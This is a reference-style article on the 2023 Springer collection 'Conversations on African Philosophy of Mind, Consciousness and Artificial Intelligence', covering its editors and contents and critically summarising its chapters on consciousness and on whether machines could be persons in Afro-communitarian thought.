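# Conversations on African Philosophy of Mind, Consciousness and Artificial Intelligence (Springer, 2023)

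## How the book was made, what it contains and how it was received

*Conversations on African Philosophy of Mind, Consciousness and Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of academic essays that Springer published on 15 August 2023. After an introduction, six chapters apply African traditions of thought to questions about mind, body and conscious experience. Another six discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and transhumanism, the movement to overcome basic human limits through science and technology. The book has viii + 201 pages, according to its catalogue entry (Attoe, Segun and colleagues, 2023).

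African philosophy is a young academic discipline, though its subject matter is old. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of African Philosophy*, systematic work began when African scholars returning from the West set out to answer the caricature of Africans in Kant, Hegel and the anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl. They started with African identity, Africa's place in history and its contributions to civilization. African philosophers also wrote about the mind: the Ghanaian Kwasi Wiredu published an essay on the concept of mind among the Akan, a people of Ghana, in 1983, and his compatriot Kwame Gyekye followed with a book on Akan thought in 1987. The publisher's description of the collection as a "first glimpse" of contemporary African thought on these subjects therefore overstates its novelty, at least on the mind.

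### The editors and their school

All five editors belong to the Conversational School of Philosophy, a professional body for African philosophy at the University of Calabar in Nigeria. Its convener, Jonathan O. Chimakonam, also founded the journal *Filosofia Theoretica*. Aribiah David Attoe, the first-named editor, lectures at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and writes on African metaphysics and the meaning of life. Samuel T. Segun wrote his doctoral thesis on an ethical theory for autonomous machines that draws on African values. When the book came out, Victor Nweke was a doctoral researcher at the University of Koblenz-Landau in Germany, and Umezurike J. Ezugwu, who earned his doctorate at Calabar, was teaching at Nigeria Maritime University.

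A search by editor can easily miss the book, because library records list Ezugwu as "John Umezurike" and Segun as "Segun Samuel Temitope". Springer's citation line for each chapter similarly has "Umezurike, J." and "Temitope, S.S.".

The school takes its name from conversational thinking, a method proposed by Chimakonam, who also devised a system of logic, Ezumezu, to support it. One philosopher defends a thesis and another attacks it. The defender revises the thesis to meet the attack, the critic then has to revise the criticism, and the exchange continues. It succeeds if both positions improve, and neither side aims at a final agreement.

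The habit shows in the titles of papers. For instance, Amara Esther Chimakonam (2021), in *Transhumanism in Africa*, criticises the philosopher Ademola Fayemi's account of personhood under the subtitle "A Conversation with Ademola Fayemi". A longer exchange includes part of the collection itself. Jonathan Chimakonam published a theory of sensation in 2019, and Ada Agada, another member of the school, discussed it in chapter 4 of the 2023 book. Agada (2024) returns to the theory in *Chimakonam's Sense-phenomenalism and the Bogey of Consciousness*, and closes by suggesting that Chimakonam may want to say more about the place of mind in it.

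Several of the chapters on AI and transhumanism also draw on Afro-communitarianism. This is a family of views, much wider than the Calabar school, on which relationships with others are central to being a person and to acting rightly. Its best-known formula is that a person is a person through other persons. In *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, the philosopher C. S. Wareham (2023) explains the idea with a story about Kenneth Kaunda, the president of Zambia, who reportedly puzzled his guests by remarking that Margaret Thatcher was "truly a person". The remark sounded obvious to Western ears, but according to Wareham, Kaunda was paying her a high compliment for achieving a kind of moral excellence.

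In this sense, personhood comes in degrees, and people can fail at it. The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti described it this way in a 1984 essay that later writers on the subject often return to. We need others' help to reach moral maturity, and we become more fully persons by helping them. Wareham adds that people who fail at personhood in this sense keep their rights, and that African moral theories include strong duties to help them.

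Communitarians disagree about how far the community makes the individual. *Artificial Selfhood and Communal Becoming* (Tjabane, 2025) contrasts Menkiti, who defines a person by reference to the surrounding community, with Gyekye, who leaves the individual more autonomy. The word "African" does not imply a consensus either. Wareham uses it for ideas that are probably more common and salient in Africa than elsewhere, and he thinks some Western thinkers have likely had similar ones.

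### From a short book to a call for papers

The collection grew out of a much smaller one, *New Conversations on the Problems of Identity, Consciousness and Mind* (Chimakonam, Egbai and colleagues, 2019), which contained three essays in 96 pages. In these essays, Jonathan Chimakonam, Segun and Attoe each proposed their own theory, under the names sense-phenomenalism, equiphenomenalism and proto-phenomenalism. All three went on to edit the 2023 collection, but Uti Ojah Egbai, the fourth author on the earlier book's cover, did not.

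For the new book, the editors sought outside authors through a call for papers (*CFP*) on the website Biopolitical Philosophy, with abstracts due by 30 March 2020 and full papers by 15 October. They wrote that debates about mind and body rarely engage with modern African philosophers "like Kwasi Wiredu, Kwame Gyekye and Jonathan Chimakonam", and that African scholars had so far had little influence on the epistemology and ethics of AI. They wanted material for teaching as well as research, and welcomed contributors from outside the African tradition as long as they engaged with it.

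Wareham independently supports the second gap, having also found that the little existing work on whether AI could be a person relied on Western conceptions. The first gap is harder to judge from the call, which puts Chimakonam, the convener of the editors' own school, beside two of the most prominent African philosophers of the last century. The call lists only Attoe, Segun, Nweke and Ezugwu as editors, and Chimakonam joined them later.

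The twelve suggested topics fall evenly into two groups. Six are about the mind:

- panpsychism and vitalism as theories of mind
- African approaches to the mind-body debate
- Western and African models of the mind compared
- African approaches to the hard problem of consciousness, which is the philosopher David Chalmers's question why experience accompanies brain processes at all
- epistemology, rationality and mind
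- the self and personal identity

The other six are about technology:

- the African ethics of AI
- robots and personhood
- robots and African communalism
- Africa's readiness for the "fourth industrial revolution", a common name for the current wave of digital technology
- transhumanism, the singularity (a predicted period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly) and the meaning of life
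- being human in a "techno-laden world"

The book came out more than three years later. Tartaglia's *Gyekye and Contemporary Idealism* (2023), which became chapter 2, was accepted on 31 January 2022, about fifteen months after the deadline for full papers, and appeared online eighteen months after that. The delay hardly matters for the essays on the mind, but it matters more for those on AI, which describe a technology that was changing quickly. At least one of them is dated. Wareham still describes the Human Brain Project, a European research programme, as aiming to reverse-engineer a human brain "by the year 2023", the year the book came out.

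### The advance list and the printed book

The editors at some stage planned twice as many chapters as the book contains. Barnes & Noble and the Max Planck Digital Library both list 26 chapters with their authors, but Springer published thirteen, counting the introduction. The longer list is an advance table of contents and includes essays that are not in the book.

The advance list is still useful because the printed table of contents, as library catalogues reproduce it, omits the authors. Other evidence settles who wrote most of the chapters. *Aristotle in Africa* (Giddy 2025), for example, republishes chapter 7 and gives its page numbers in the collection. The advance list is the only evidence for who wrote chapters 3, 6 and 11. Attributing chapter 5 requires a small inference. The list names "Clarton Fambisai" as the author of an essay on the same argument, and *A Novel Reply to the Knowledge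 Argument* (Mangadza 2019), a University of Pretoria doctoral thesis by C. F. Mangadza, defends the same position as the chapter. Fambisai and Mangadza are very probably the same person. By similar reasoning, the "Amara Esther" listed for chapter 9 is probably Amara Esther Chimakonam.

| Chapter | Title | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction | |
| Part I | *Conversations on Mind, Body and Consciousness* | |
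| 2 | Gyekye and Contemporary Idealism | James Tartaglia |
| 3 | A Central State Materialistic Interpretation of the Yoruba Concept of Person: A Critique | Oladele Balogun (advance list) |
| 4 | Between Sense-Phenomenalism, Equi-phenomenalism, Quasi-physicalism, and Proto-panpsychism | Ada Agada |
| 5 | An Alternative Response to the Knowledge Argument | C. F. Mangadza (probable) |
| 6 | Epistemological Implications of Chimakonam's Theory of Sense-Phenomenalism | Maduka Enyimba (advance list) |
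| 7 | Traditional African Philosophy of Mind and World: Facilitating a Dialogue | Patrick Giddy |
| Part II | *Conversations on Africa and Some Major Themes of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* | |
| 8 | Transhumanism, Singularity and the Meaning of Life: An Afrofuturist Perspective | Ojochogwu Abdul |
| 9 | Transhumanism, Immortality and the Question of Life's Meaning | Aribiah David Attoe and Amara Esther Chimakonam (probable) |
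| 10 | African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility | Thaddeus Metz |
| 11 | Can AI Attain Personhood in African Thought? | Diana Ofana (advance list) |
| 12 | Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood | C. S. Wareham |
| 13 | Applying a Principle of Explicability to AI Research in Africa | Mary Carman and Benjamin Rosman |

About ten of the announced essays appear in the book, several under new titles. That count includes Agada's chapter, which may be a different essay from the one he announced, because that one was on vital force and the published chapter compares four theories of mind.

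Much of the announced work missing from the book was by its editors. Attoe had announced an essay on the hard problem. Segun had announced two, one on making African ethics computational and one questioning equiphenomenalism, his own theory from the 2019 book. Nweke was to write on "proto-mind" and Ezugwu on AI and personhood. Chapter 9 is the only one of the twelve with an editor among its authors. The list also included a reply to Segun by Nelson Osuala, placed directly after Segun's essay on equiphenomenalism. The missing exchange is a loss for a book with *Conversations* in its title. Its contributors discuss the theories of 2019, but the theorists have no chapter in which to answer.

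Chapters 12 and 13 were not on the advance list, and both draw on work already in print. A note on the first page of chapter 12 identifies it as a reprint of Wareham (2021), an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*. Chapter 13 has the same abstract as Carman and Rosman (2020), an article in the same journal, so it is also a reprint, or very nearly one. Segun was lead guest editor of a special issue of the journal on the ethics of AI, which may explain the connection. Metz's chapter had also appeared before, in 2021. Of the four chapters on AI, only chapter 11 seems to have been new. The book therefore did less to fill the second of its two gaps than the contents page suggests, though a teacher who wants the essays in one place may not mind.

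### Reviews and citations

Enyimba's (2021) four-page review in the *South African Journal of Philosophy* covers the 2019 volume, *New Conversations on the Problems of Identity, Consciousness and Mind*, but is easily mistaken for a review of the present collection, which came out two years after the review. If the advance list is correct about chapter 6, Enyimba then wrote an essay for the sequel on one of the theories he had reviewed.

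Contributors have also cited or reprinted their own chapters, but this is little evidence that the collection has found readers beyond the people who made it. Agada cited his chapter in a 2024 article in *Filosofia Theoretica*, the journal that Chimakonam founded, and Giddy reprinted his own chapter in a 2025 book.

Tjabane's master's research report of March 2025 is a more telling case. It is about whether a machine could attain personhood in Menkiti's sense, which is close to the subject of chapters 11 and 12, and it comes from the university where Attoe lectures. Its bibliography includes Wareham's 2021 article but not the collection. Readers who find earlier versions of the AI essays will tend to cite those, so a citation count for the book would understate how much people have used its essays.

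## What the book says about mind and consciousness

The hard problem of consciousness underlies most of the first part of the book. When someone eats a mango, nerves carry signals from the tongue to the brain, which sorts them and prompts the eater to say "sweet". Neuroscientists can hope to explain this by finding the mechanisms responsible, which David Chalmers calls the easy problem. His hard problem is to explain why the mango also tastes of something to the person eating it. Agada contrasts taste and other experiences with genes. Biologists could describe what a gene does and then identify it with DNA, but he doesn't think experience can be explained this way.

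Physicalists hold that everything, including the mind, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. Eliminative physicalists answer Chalmers by denying that such experience exists, while reductive physicalists accept that it exists and identify it with something in the brain. Dualists hold that mind and matter are fundamentally different kinds of thing, and panpsychists think that mentality is fundamental and present throughout nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, physicalism offers a simple picture of the world but arguably cannot explain how consciousness emerges, while dualism makes it very hard to understand how mind and brain interact.

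### Sense-phenomenalism and the taste on the tongue

Jonathan Chimakonam arrived at his view of consciousness through his work on personal identity. In the 2019 book that preceded the collection, he argues that a person's identity lies in what others can observe about them. He bases this on his understanding of African ideas of the person, in which a community identifies someone by bodily features that everyone can see, without needing anything private. From this he develops sense-phenomenalism, a "body-only" theory that rejects private experience altogether.

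When someone tastes the mango, the tongue picks up sensory information, which Chimakonam calls data, and sends it to the brain. In Agada's account of the theory, the brain decodes the data much as a computer would, without understanding them. This produces *sata* (singular *satum*), neural codes in a form that a sense organ can receive. The sata go back to the tongue, where the sensation of taste occurs. Chimakonam believes that philosophers have mistaken this last step for an experience in the mind. If he is right, there is no such experience for Chalmers to ask about.

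Agada's 2024 article is mostly about whether this works. He first points out that Chimakonam keeps using the vocabulary he wants to abolish, such as when he calls sata "ideas" and says they come from "the engine of the mind". If a mind makes sata, then minds exist, and sata look very much like mental events. Agada then considers a more charitable reading, in which an unthinking brain makes the sata. The tongue still has to receive them, and the person has to be aware that something is happening there. Agada argues that this awareness must have a subjective side, so Chimakonam has moved the mind from the head to the sense organ instead of eliminating it. A scientist with electrodes could record the nerve activity that goes with the taste, but could not find the taste itself on the tongue. In Agada's view, sense-phenomenalism could be a body-only theory only if Chimakonam gave up sata entirely.

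Agada also anticipates a reply based on the 2019 essay, where Chimakonam writes that experience occurs when sense organs make contact with the objective world. On this account, the mind contains no sense organs and no objects, so no experience can occur in it. Chimakonam could say that he only ever meant this contact by "experience". Agada answers with the example of egusi, a Nigerian dish. Two people can eat it and describe the taste to each other, but each has a taste that the other cannot share.

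The egusi example probably would not persuade Chimakonam. He could say that the two diners have different tongues and receive different sata, and that nothing else about the meal is private. Agada also relies on the claim that mind and consciousness imply each other, which is open to question. Earlier in the same article he cites the philosopher Ned Block, who distinguishes having information available for thought and action from having felt experience. Chimakonam could accept that we have minds in the first sense and still deny felt experience. He would have to rewrite several sentences of his essay, but he could keep his theory.

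Phantom pain, which Agada does not raise in the article, seems a harder case for Chimakonam. Many people who have lost a hand still feel pain in it. If sensation occurs at the sense organ, this pain would have to occur in a hand that no longer exists. Chimakonam could place the pain in the nerves of the stump, but the patient feels it in the fingers, and that seems difficult to explain without giving the brain a larger role in sensation than he allows.

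In the article, Agada mentions machines only as a comparison. He complains that Chimakonam reduces people to machines that compute data and sata, when people plainly understand themselves and their surroundings. He does not discuss whether a machine could be conscious. The section headings in the first part of the 2023 book do not mention machines either, nor do Tartaglia's and Mangadza's abstracts for chapters 2 and 5. Giddy does not discuss machines in chapter 7.

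In chapter 6, Enyimba applies sense-phenomenalism to the theory of knowledge and connects this with personal identity. The theory raises questions about both. Chimakonam compares the relation between sata and data to that between a shadow and a human being. If we sense only the shadow, he needs to explain how we know anything about an object such as a mango. A body-only view of identity also gives other people unusual authority. On this view, a man who wakes up with no memories is still the same man, provided that his neighbours can recognise him, and they may know who he is better than he does. Some readers will find that attractive, and it suits a theory that starts from the community. It fits less well with the idea that someone left unrecognisable by an accident could be sure of being the same person.

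### Equiphenomenalism, proto-phenomenalism and proto-panpsychism

Segun's theory, equiphenomenalism, denies that experience is a by-product of brain activity. The similarly named epiphenomenalism holds that experience is a by-product and has no effects of its own. According to the summary of Segun's book with Chimakonam and Attoe, qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as sweetness, are fundamental and necessary, and consciousness is possible only if they occur at the same time as the neural activity. Agada classes Segun as a reductive physicalist because consciousness, on this theory, still ultimately depends on neural processes.

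Chalmers could accept much of this, but he wants to know why neural activity comes with experience, and saying that it must does little to explain why. Segun needs to identify something about the activity that makes the experience necessary.

Attoe's proto-phenomenalism eliminates the mind. He holds that "mind" is just a word for activities and processes in the brain. The 2019 summary lists large consequences, including for religion and for whether our existence has meaning, as well as the possibility of "thought engineering", which it does not define.

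Agada calls Attoe an eliminativist, though the label does not fit very well. If "mind" refers to brain activity, then minds exist, and most philosophers would call that view reductive. Agada also finds it hard to say whether Chimakonam's sense-phenomenalism is eliminativist or reductive, and his use of "eliminativist" for both positions makes the question less clear. But Chimakonam writes that "qualia or conscious experience simply cannot exist", which makes him an eliminativist about experience in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever he thinks about the mind.

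Unlike Chimakonam, Agada argues that consciousness is real. He thinks we cannot get rid of the concept for that reason and, more importantly, because consciousness is fundamental and found throughout the universe. He calls the view proto-panpsychism, since it places a basic form of mind everywhere, not human thoughts and feelings. The view belongs to a wider system called consolationism. *Rethinking the metaphysical questions of mind, matter, freedom, determinism, purpose* (Agada, 2019) presents the system as rooted in African thought but applicable everywhere. Agada (2021) develops it in a book that draws on ubuntu, négritude and Chimakonam's Ezumezu logic.

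Proto-panpsychism has the advantage that Agada doesn't have to explain how experience arises from wholly mindless matter. But he does have to explain how the traces of mind in every part of a person's body add up to one person tasting one mango, which philosophers call the combination problem. His criticism of Chimakonam does not help him here, because a dualist or a reductive physicalist could make the same criticism.

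### Akan accounts of the soul, the spirit and the mind

Quasi-physicalism, the remaining theory in the title of Agada's chapter, comes from Kwasi Wiredu. *A critique of the concept of quasi-physicalism in Akan philosophy* (2013) credits him with the idea and names another Akan philosopher, Safro Kwame, as a firm supporter. Kwame called his own version "quasi-materialism" in a 2004 essay. Agada discusses the two versions together in his 2024 article, so he very probably has both in mind in the chapter.

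The theory is part of a long argument about what a person is made of. Wiredu (1998), in *Akan philosophical psychology*, describes traditional Akan philosophy as essentially a philosophy of the person. Besides the body, *honam*, the Akan speak of the *ōkra*, usually translated as "soul", which keeps a person alive, and the *sunsum*, or "spirit". Gyekye and several other writers consider the *ōkra* and *sunsum* spiritual, while Wiredu and Kwame call them quasi-physical. Roughly, something quasi-physical resembles a physical thing, for instance in having a location or an appearance, but is not bound by some of the usual physical laws, which is how most people imagine ghosts.

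Wiredu treats the mind, *adwene*, differently. As Agada summarises his view, the mind is a logical construct out of thoughts that have occurred or may occur, rather than a thing, and these thoughts have their basis in the brain. The average family is the same sort of construct. We can say true things about it even though it is not an actual family.

Akan philosophers have criticised one another's accounts at length. *A critique of the concept of quasi-physicalism in Akan philosophy* concludes that the notion is flawed in several ways and indefensible. One difficulty is that anyone who says a thing is not subject to some physical laws ought to say which ones. Gyekye accepts that the sunsum is the basis of an individual's personality, but attacks other writers who say the same, including Wiredu. Majeed (2020), in *An Analysis of Kwame Gyekye’s Conception of ‘Sunsum’ in Akan Philosophy*, finds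 some of these attacks inaccurate and thinks they make Gyekye's own position hard to understand.

In chapter 5, Mangadza applies Wiredu's concept of mind to a famous argument against physicalism. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. But she already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that physicalism leaves out some facts, though he later changed his mind. The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary learns no new fact. She gains abilities, such as imagining or recognising red, as someone does when learning to ride a bicycle.

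Mangadza reads Wiredu as holding, like Lewis, that the mind is a cognitive ability, but uses this view against Lewis's reply. If the mind is an ability, then what Mary gains is part of having a mind, and it counts as real knowledge even though it is know-how. Mangadza's doctoral thesis develops this argument at length, then concludes that subjective experience is a mental property that emerges from the physical. This is property dualism, the view that there is only one kind of stuff but some of its properties are not physical.

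The weak point in the argument is the step from know-how to property dualism. Lewis accepted that know-how is knowledge but denied that it is knowledge of a further fact, and Jackson's argument needs such a fact. Someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains new knowledge, but this doesn't show that bicycles have non-physical properties. Wiredu is also an odd source of support for property dualism, because he bases thoughts in the brain and denies that the mind is an entity. Mangadza shows that Wiredu's account of the mind bears on the debate about Mary, but it seems to help Lewis at least as much as Jackson.

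Tartaglia uses Akan thought against materialism more broadly. He traces the dominance of materialism in Western philosophy of mind to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which attacked the idea of the mind as a ghost inside the machine of the body and blamed it largely on Descartes. Tartaglia argues that the existence and nature of traditional Akan philosophy cast serious doubt on some of the motives behind materialism. One reason they might is that if the soul were a mistake peculiar to European philosophy, we would not expect to find something like it in Ghana. This is a good reply to Ryle's history, but materialists have other arguments, and many separate cultures could have made the same mistake.

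Scholars usually read Gyekye as a dualist, as Agada does in 2024 with some hesitation. Tartaglia thinks Gyekye never meant the division between body and soul to be fundamental, and cites an earlier article by Agada in support. He prefers to align Akan philosophy with contemporary idealism, which puts experience first in its account of reality. His version distinguishes a "phenomenal" conception of experience, as particular things that appear to someone, such as a colour or a pain, from a "horizonal" conception, as the whole space within which anything appears. A dream, for example, has a cast and scenery, but there is also the dream itself, which contains everything in it and vanishes when the dreamer wakes. Tartaglia uses this distinction to interpret the sunsum and the ōkra, and adds that there is always an independent reality beyond the horizon.

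This last point is his reason for rejecting panpsychism, which he thinks fits poorly with the Akan commitment to transcendence, or something beyond the world of appearances. In chapter 4, Agada defends a form of panpsychism that he also traces to African thought, and an exchange between the two writers would have been good to include.

### The Yoruba person

There is a similar disagreement about the Yoruba of south-western Nigeria. In *Orı́ and neuroscience*, Gbadamosi (2018) uses Bolaji Idowu's account, on which a human being is *ara* (body) plus *ẹ̀mí* (spirit). Gbadamosi asks whether free will is compatible with the findings of neuroscience and the Yoruba idea of *orí*, which literally means "head" but also refers to the bearer of a person's destiny. *Human Personality and the Yoruba Worldview* (2009) reports that scholars have interpreted the Yoruba view of the person in terms of monism,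 dualism, soft determinism, fatalism and naturalism.

Balogun, who probably wrote chapter 3, criticises a reading of the Yoruba view based on central-state materialism, the theory, best known from D. M. Armstrong, that mental states are states of the central nervous system. The ẹ̀mí, or spirit, is an obvious obstacle to this reading because it is not a state of the brain. Balogun also discusses Descartes, which makes sense because a reader who rejects the materialist interpretation may adopt a Cartesian one instead. *A Critical Analysis of the Yorùbá Conception of Person* (Adekanye, 2020) likewise contrasts the Yoruba view with Descartes's division into mind and body.

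Balogun needs to show both that Yoruba beliefs about the person do not fit central-state materialism and that the theory is false. Evidence from language and custom can settle the first claim. He has a section criticising the theory, but Yoruba beliefs are much weaker evidence that it is false, unless there is independent reason to think those beliefs are true.

### Giddy on Tempels and Lonergan

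Giddy looks for an African view of the mind in general, not the view of one people. This approach risks overgeneralizing. Wiredu (1987) complained of "too much easy generalizing about African traditional philosophy" when he explained why he limited himself to the Akan in *The concept of mind with particular reference to the language and thought*.

Giddy argues that the African view is not a dualism, even though it gives persons a spiritual reality. He thinks it looks dualist only to people who already divide the world into objective bodies and private experience. He associates this division with modern science, which arose after African traditional thought. That tradition starts from a person who can take charge of their own life and grow, with the help of others, towards an ideal of what a human being should be.

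Giddy's main source is Placide Tempels, a Belgian missionary who held that force is the basic category of Bantu thought, as being is in Western philosophy. On this view, things are what they do, and they can strengthen or weaken one another. The philosopher Bernard Matolino objects that Tempels took this idea of force from magic and irrational fears. Giddy replies that Tempels explicitly denied that the influence was supernatural, and gives teaching as an everyday example. The more a good teacher does, the more the pupil does for themselves, whereas the more one billiard ball pushes another, the less the second does for itself. The South African philosopher Augustine Shutte called this kind of influence between people interpersonal causality, and argued that the more someone is personally involved in my act, the more the act is my own.

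This makes force much less mysterious, though it does not show that Tempels described Bantu thought correctly. Giddy finds a "remarkable congruency" between Tempels's account and the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas, and mentions that Tempels would have studied Aquinas at seminary. Giddy treats the resemblance as an opening for dialogue between the traditions, but it could equally be a sign that Tempels read into Bantu thought the ideas he had learned in Belgium.

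To connect this view with modern philosophy, Giddy draws on Bernard Lonergan, a Catholic philosopher who distinguished two meanings of "objective". In the first sense, an ibis is objective when it avoids a windowpane, because it is dealing with what is out there. People can also be objective in a second sense, by weighing evidence and reaching a reasonable judgement. By this second standard, minds and personal growth are as real as bodies, because we have good evidence for them. Lonergan adds that nobody can consistently reject the standard, since anyone who did so would have to give reasons. Giddy would therefore like teachers of introductory courses to ask "What am I doing when I am knowing?" instead of asking how we can be sure that we know anything.

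Giddy applies this to Thomas Nagel's claim that we could know everything about a bat's body and brain and still not know what it is like to be a bat. He thinks Nagel has confused being aware of one's experience with knowing about it. He argues that we have to interpret evidence even to understand ourselves, and that with enough imagination a novelist can enter into the life of the other sex and an ethologist into that of a dog. That is a fair point, but Nagel's claim was about what we could learn from biology alone, and the ethologist also relies on imagination.

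Giddy mentions the hard problem only briefly, as a question that arises if only bodily things are real. But Chalmers raises it because he thinks experience is real and wants to know how it is connected to the brain. Someone who followed Lonergan and judged, on good evidence, that brains and tastes both exist could still ask why one comes with the other.

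## Whether a machine could be a person

In chapter 11 of the collection, Diana Ekor Ofana argues that robots cannot attain personhood in African thought. In chapter 12, Wareham argues that an artificial intelligence could be a person on at least one African account. The two chapters may disagree less than they appear to, because African philosophers use "person" in two senses and Wareham's argument concerns only one of them.

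### Two senses of "person"

Wareham calls the two senses minimal and maximal. Minimal personhood is the threshold a being must meet to have the full moral status and rights of a person. Western philosophers usually mean this sense when they argue about abortion or the rights of great apes. A hospital needs something like it to choose between a conscious patient and one in a vegetative state when only one can have dialysis. Maximal personhood is the moral excellence that Kaunda praised in Thatcher and that Menkiti says people can fail to reach.

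According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, the word *onipa* in ordinary Akan speech can mean either a human being or someone who has earned a certain standing. People may call a man who brings up other people's children and helps build a bridge "a real person", and say that his neighbour who stays at home is "not a person". Wiredu takes such remarks literally and holds that personhood comes in degrees. On his view, higher degrees bring social privileges, but every human being has a basic dignity and unconditional rights because every human being has an *ōkra*, or soul. Gyekye thinks the remarks are only about character and status. He holds that people are persons from the start because of what they are, above all because they have the capacity for reason.

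On Wiredu's view, calling an adult "not a person" is an insult that implies some respect, because it holds the adult responsible. Nobody would say it of a colt, which can never become a moral agent. A machine could therefore be a person only if it were also capable of failing at personhood. But Wiredu also requires a person to be human, which rules machines out. Gyekye's emphasis on reason looks more promising for machines, although he too was writing about human persons.

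### Ofana's case against robots

Ofana sets out the Afro-communitarian idea of personhood, compares it with what robots and AI could have, and concludes that robots cannot attain it. Pointing out what present machines lack would show only that robots have not attained personhood. To support her conclusion, she needs to identify an obstacle that no engineer could remove.

A requirement that persons be human would be such an obstacle, and many African philosophers seem to accept one. Bambale (2024), in *Intelligent Systems and Personhood*, reports that virtually all the scholars he discusses assume that only humans can become persons, though he argues for admitting machines. *Personhood, Animals And Robots In African Philosophy* (2019), the abstract of a conference talk, excludes robots from the moral community for more or less the same reasons it excludes animals. But Tshivhase (2023), in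 *Social Robots as Persons in Community*, says the Afro-communitarian view already accommodates animals and the environment, and asks whether it could also accommodate social robots. If she is right about animals, critics of robots need an objection other than that robots are not human.

Ofana and Wareham could both be right if her conclusion concerns maximal personhood, the more usual sense in African thought. A machine might have a right not to be destroyed and still be incapable of moral excellence. But the two positions would conflict over helping machines towards moral maturity. People might owe this help to a machine that met the minimal threshold, as they owe it to one another, but there would be little point in giving it if no machine could ever benefit.

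### Wareham's use of Metz

Wareham first rejects the idea that being human makes someone a person in the minimal sense. He finds a version of it in the philosopher Godfrey Tangwa, who writes that, from an African perspective, an infant or a person with a severe mental disability deserves no less moral consideration than a rational adult. Wareham considers the criterion arbitrary unless someone can say what is special about humans. He also thinks it gives the wrong result for a baby born without a brain. Most people would think it wrong to save that baby if it meant letting a healthy person die, though both are equally human.

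The example of the baby is a good reason to doubt that being human is *enough* for personhood. But it does not bear on whether being human is *necessary*, and machines are excluded only if it is. Wareham therefore has to rely on the charge of arbitrariness, which is strongest for an imagined machine that reproduces everything humans do and feel.

He then turns to Thaddeus Metz, who wrote chapter 10 of the collection and has developed perhaps the most detailed African account of minimal personhood. Metz starts from the value that many African moral traditions place on harmony. On his theory, a person must have two capacities:

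- A *subject* of communal relationships can think of itself and others as a "we", work with them towards shared ends, and care about them, for instance by feeling good when their lives go well.
- An *object* of communal relationships is something that typical human beings could include in a "we", whose goals they could share, with which they could sympathise, and which they could harm or benefit.

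Beings with both capacities have the highest moral status. A rock has neither and ranks lowest. Most animals can only be objects. Humans who can no longer be subjects, such as people with severe dementia, rank above animals because other humans can identify with them much more easily. Metz considers this an advantage of his theory, since many people think they owe more to such a person than to a chimpanzee with similar abilities.

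Three made-up cases show how the two conditions work. The first is a pet dog. Its owners include it in the family and can harm or benefit it, so it is an object. It may also seem to care about them. Metz doubts that most animals can return human care in the required way, in which case the dog would not be a person. Wareham asks whether dogs would be persons if they turned out to identify with humans as part of their pack, but leaves the question open.

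A chatbot that thousands of people love but that feels nothing would not be a subject, because it doesn't care about anyone. It may not be an object either. Its users sympathise with it, but Metz also requires that they be able to harm or benefit it, and it is hard to see how anyone could do either to something with no feelings or interests. He also compares how well humans can identify with different beings "upon full empirical information", so affection that depends on a mistake about the chatbot should not count. On this reading, the chatbot ranks below a mouse, however many people love it.

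The last case is a machine that really cares about people but that people cannot warm to. It can be a subject of communal relationships but not an object of them, so Metz would have to deny it full personhood. This seems unfair to the machine, which has done nothing wrong. Metz can reply that what matters is what human nature allows, and that people could get over an ordinary prejudice. But if the aversion were part of human nature, the machine would lose its status because of a fact about us. Wareham has a similar worry about people with severe deformities, whom others may find harder to identify with. A small change to the theory would help. In *Robots and dignity from an Afro-communitarian perspective* (2024), a doctoral thesis mainly about how technology affects human dignity, the test is whether someone can be a subject *or* an object of communal relationships, and the machine would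 pass it.

### Could an AI meet both conditions?

Wareham asks what we should do if a machine appeared to have these capacities, without trying to prove that such a machine will ever exist. His main example of how this might happen is the Human Brain Project, whose developer, Henry Markram, hoped that the finished brain would speak and behave much as people do. Many neuroscientists protested against the project's direction in 2014, and Markram soon lost control of it. The project ended in September 2023, the month after the book came out, leaving brain atlases and a shared digital research platform but no artificial brain that could talk. Companies did build machines that could talk by training language models on text, a method closer to the "bottom-up" route that Wareham mentions in passing.

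For the second condition, Wareham relies on fiction and on research about robots. Viewers feel for the robot in *Chappie* and share the anger of Maeve, the android who becomes self-aware in *Westworld*. People also treat real robots as companions, and sometimes as romantic partners. The fictional examples are weak evidence, because a human actor plays Maeve and the writers have given her a human inner life. The evidence from real robots is better, but it mostly shows that people *can* include a machine in a "we". They would also have to be able to harm or benefit it, and they probably could if it were already a subject, with feelings about how others fare. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the first condition.

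### The objection that machines only simulate care

John Searle and Ned Block are Wareham's main opponents here. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rule book. The man's answers are good, but he doesn't understand them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation it could have. Wareham takes both to imply that a machine's apparent empathy would be simulation, without the emotions a subject needs.

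He answers partly that future artificial beings may be organic or hybrid, in which case arguments about computers might not apply to them. He has two other replies for machines.

One argument is that we should err on the side of generosity. Societies have denied equal status to slaves, to women and to whole racial groups, and these were terrible wrongs. The ancient Egyptians gave cats an extremely high status, which did much less harm. So, other things being equal, a machine that consistently appears to care about people should get the benefit of the doubt.

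The argument is persuasive when treating a machine well requires little sacrifice. If people refrain from insulting or tormenting a machine that turns out to feel nothing, they lose almost nothing. But Wareham explains that we also need the concept of minimal personhood to decide whom to save when we cannot save everyone. If firefighters treated a robot as a person and rescued it first, and the robot was an empty imitation, a human being could die for nothing. Unlike Egyptian cats, software is also easy to copy, so a mistake about one system could create a million false persons at once, each with a claim equal to a human's. Wareham's "other things being equal" has to exclude all these cases. The argument that remains is a good one for treating machines kindly when we are unsure about them, but a much weaker one for treating them as our equals.

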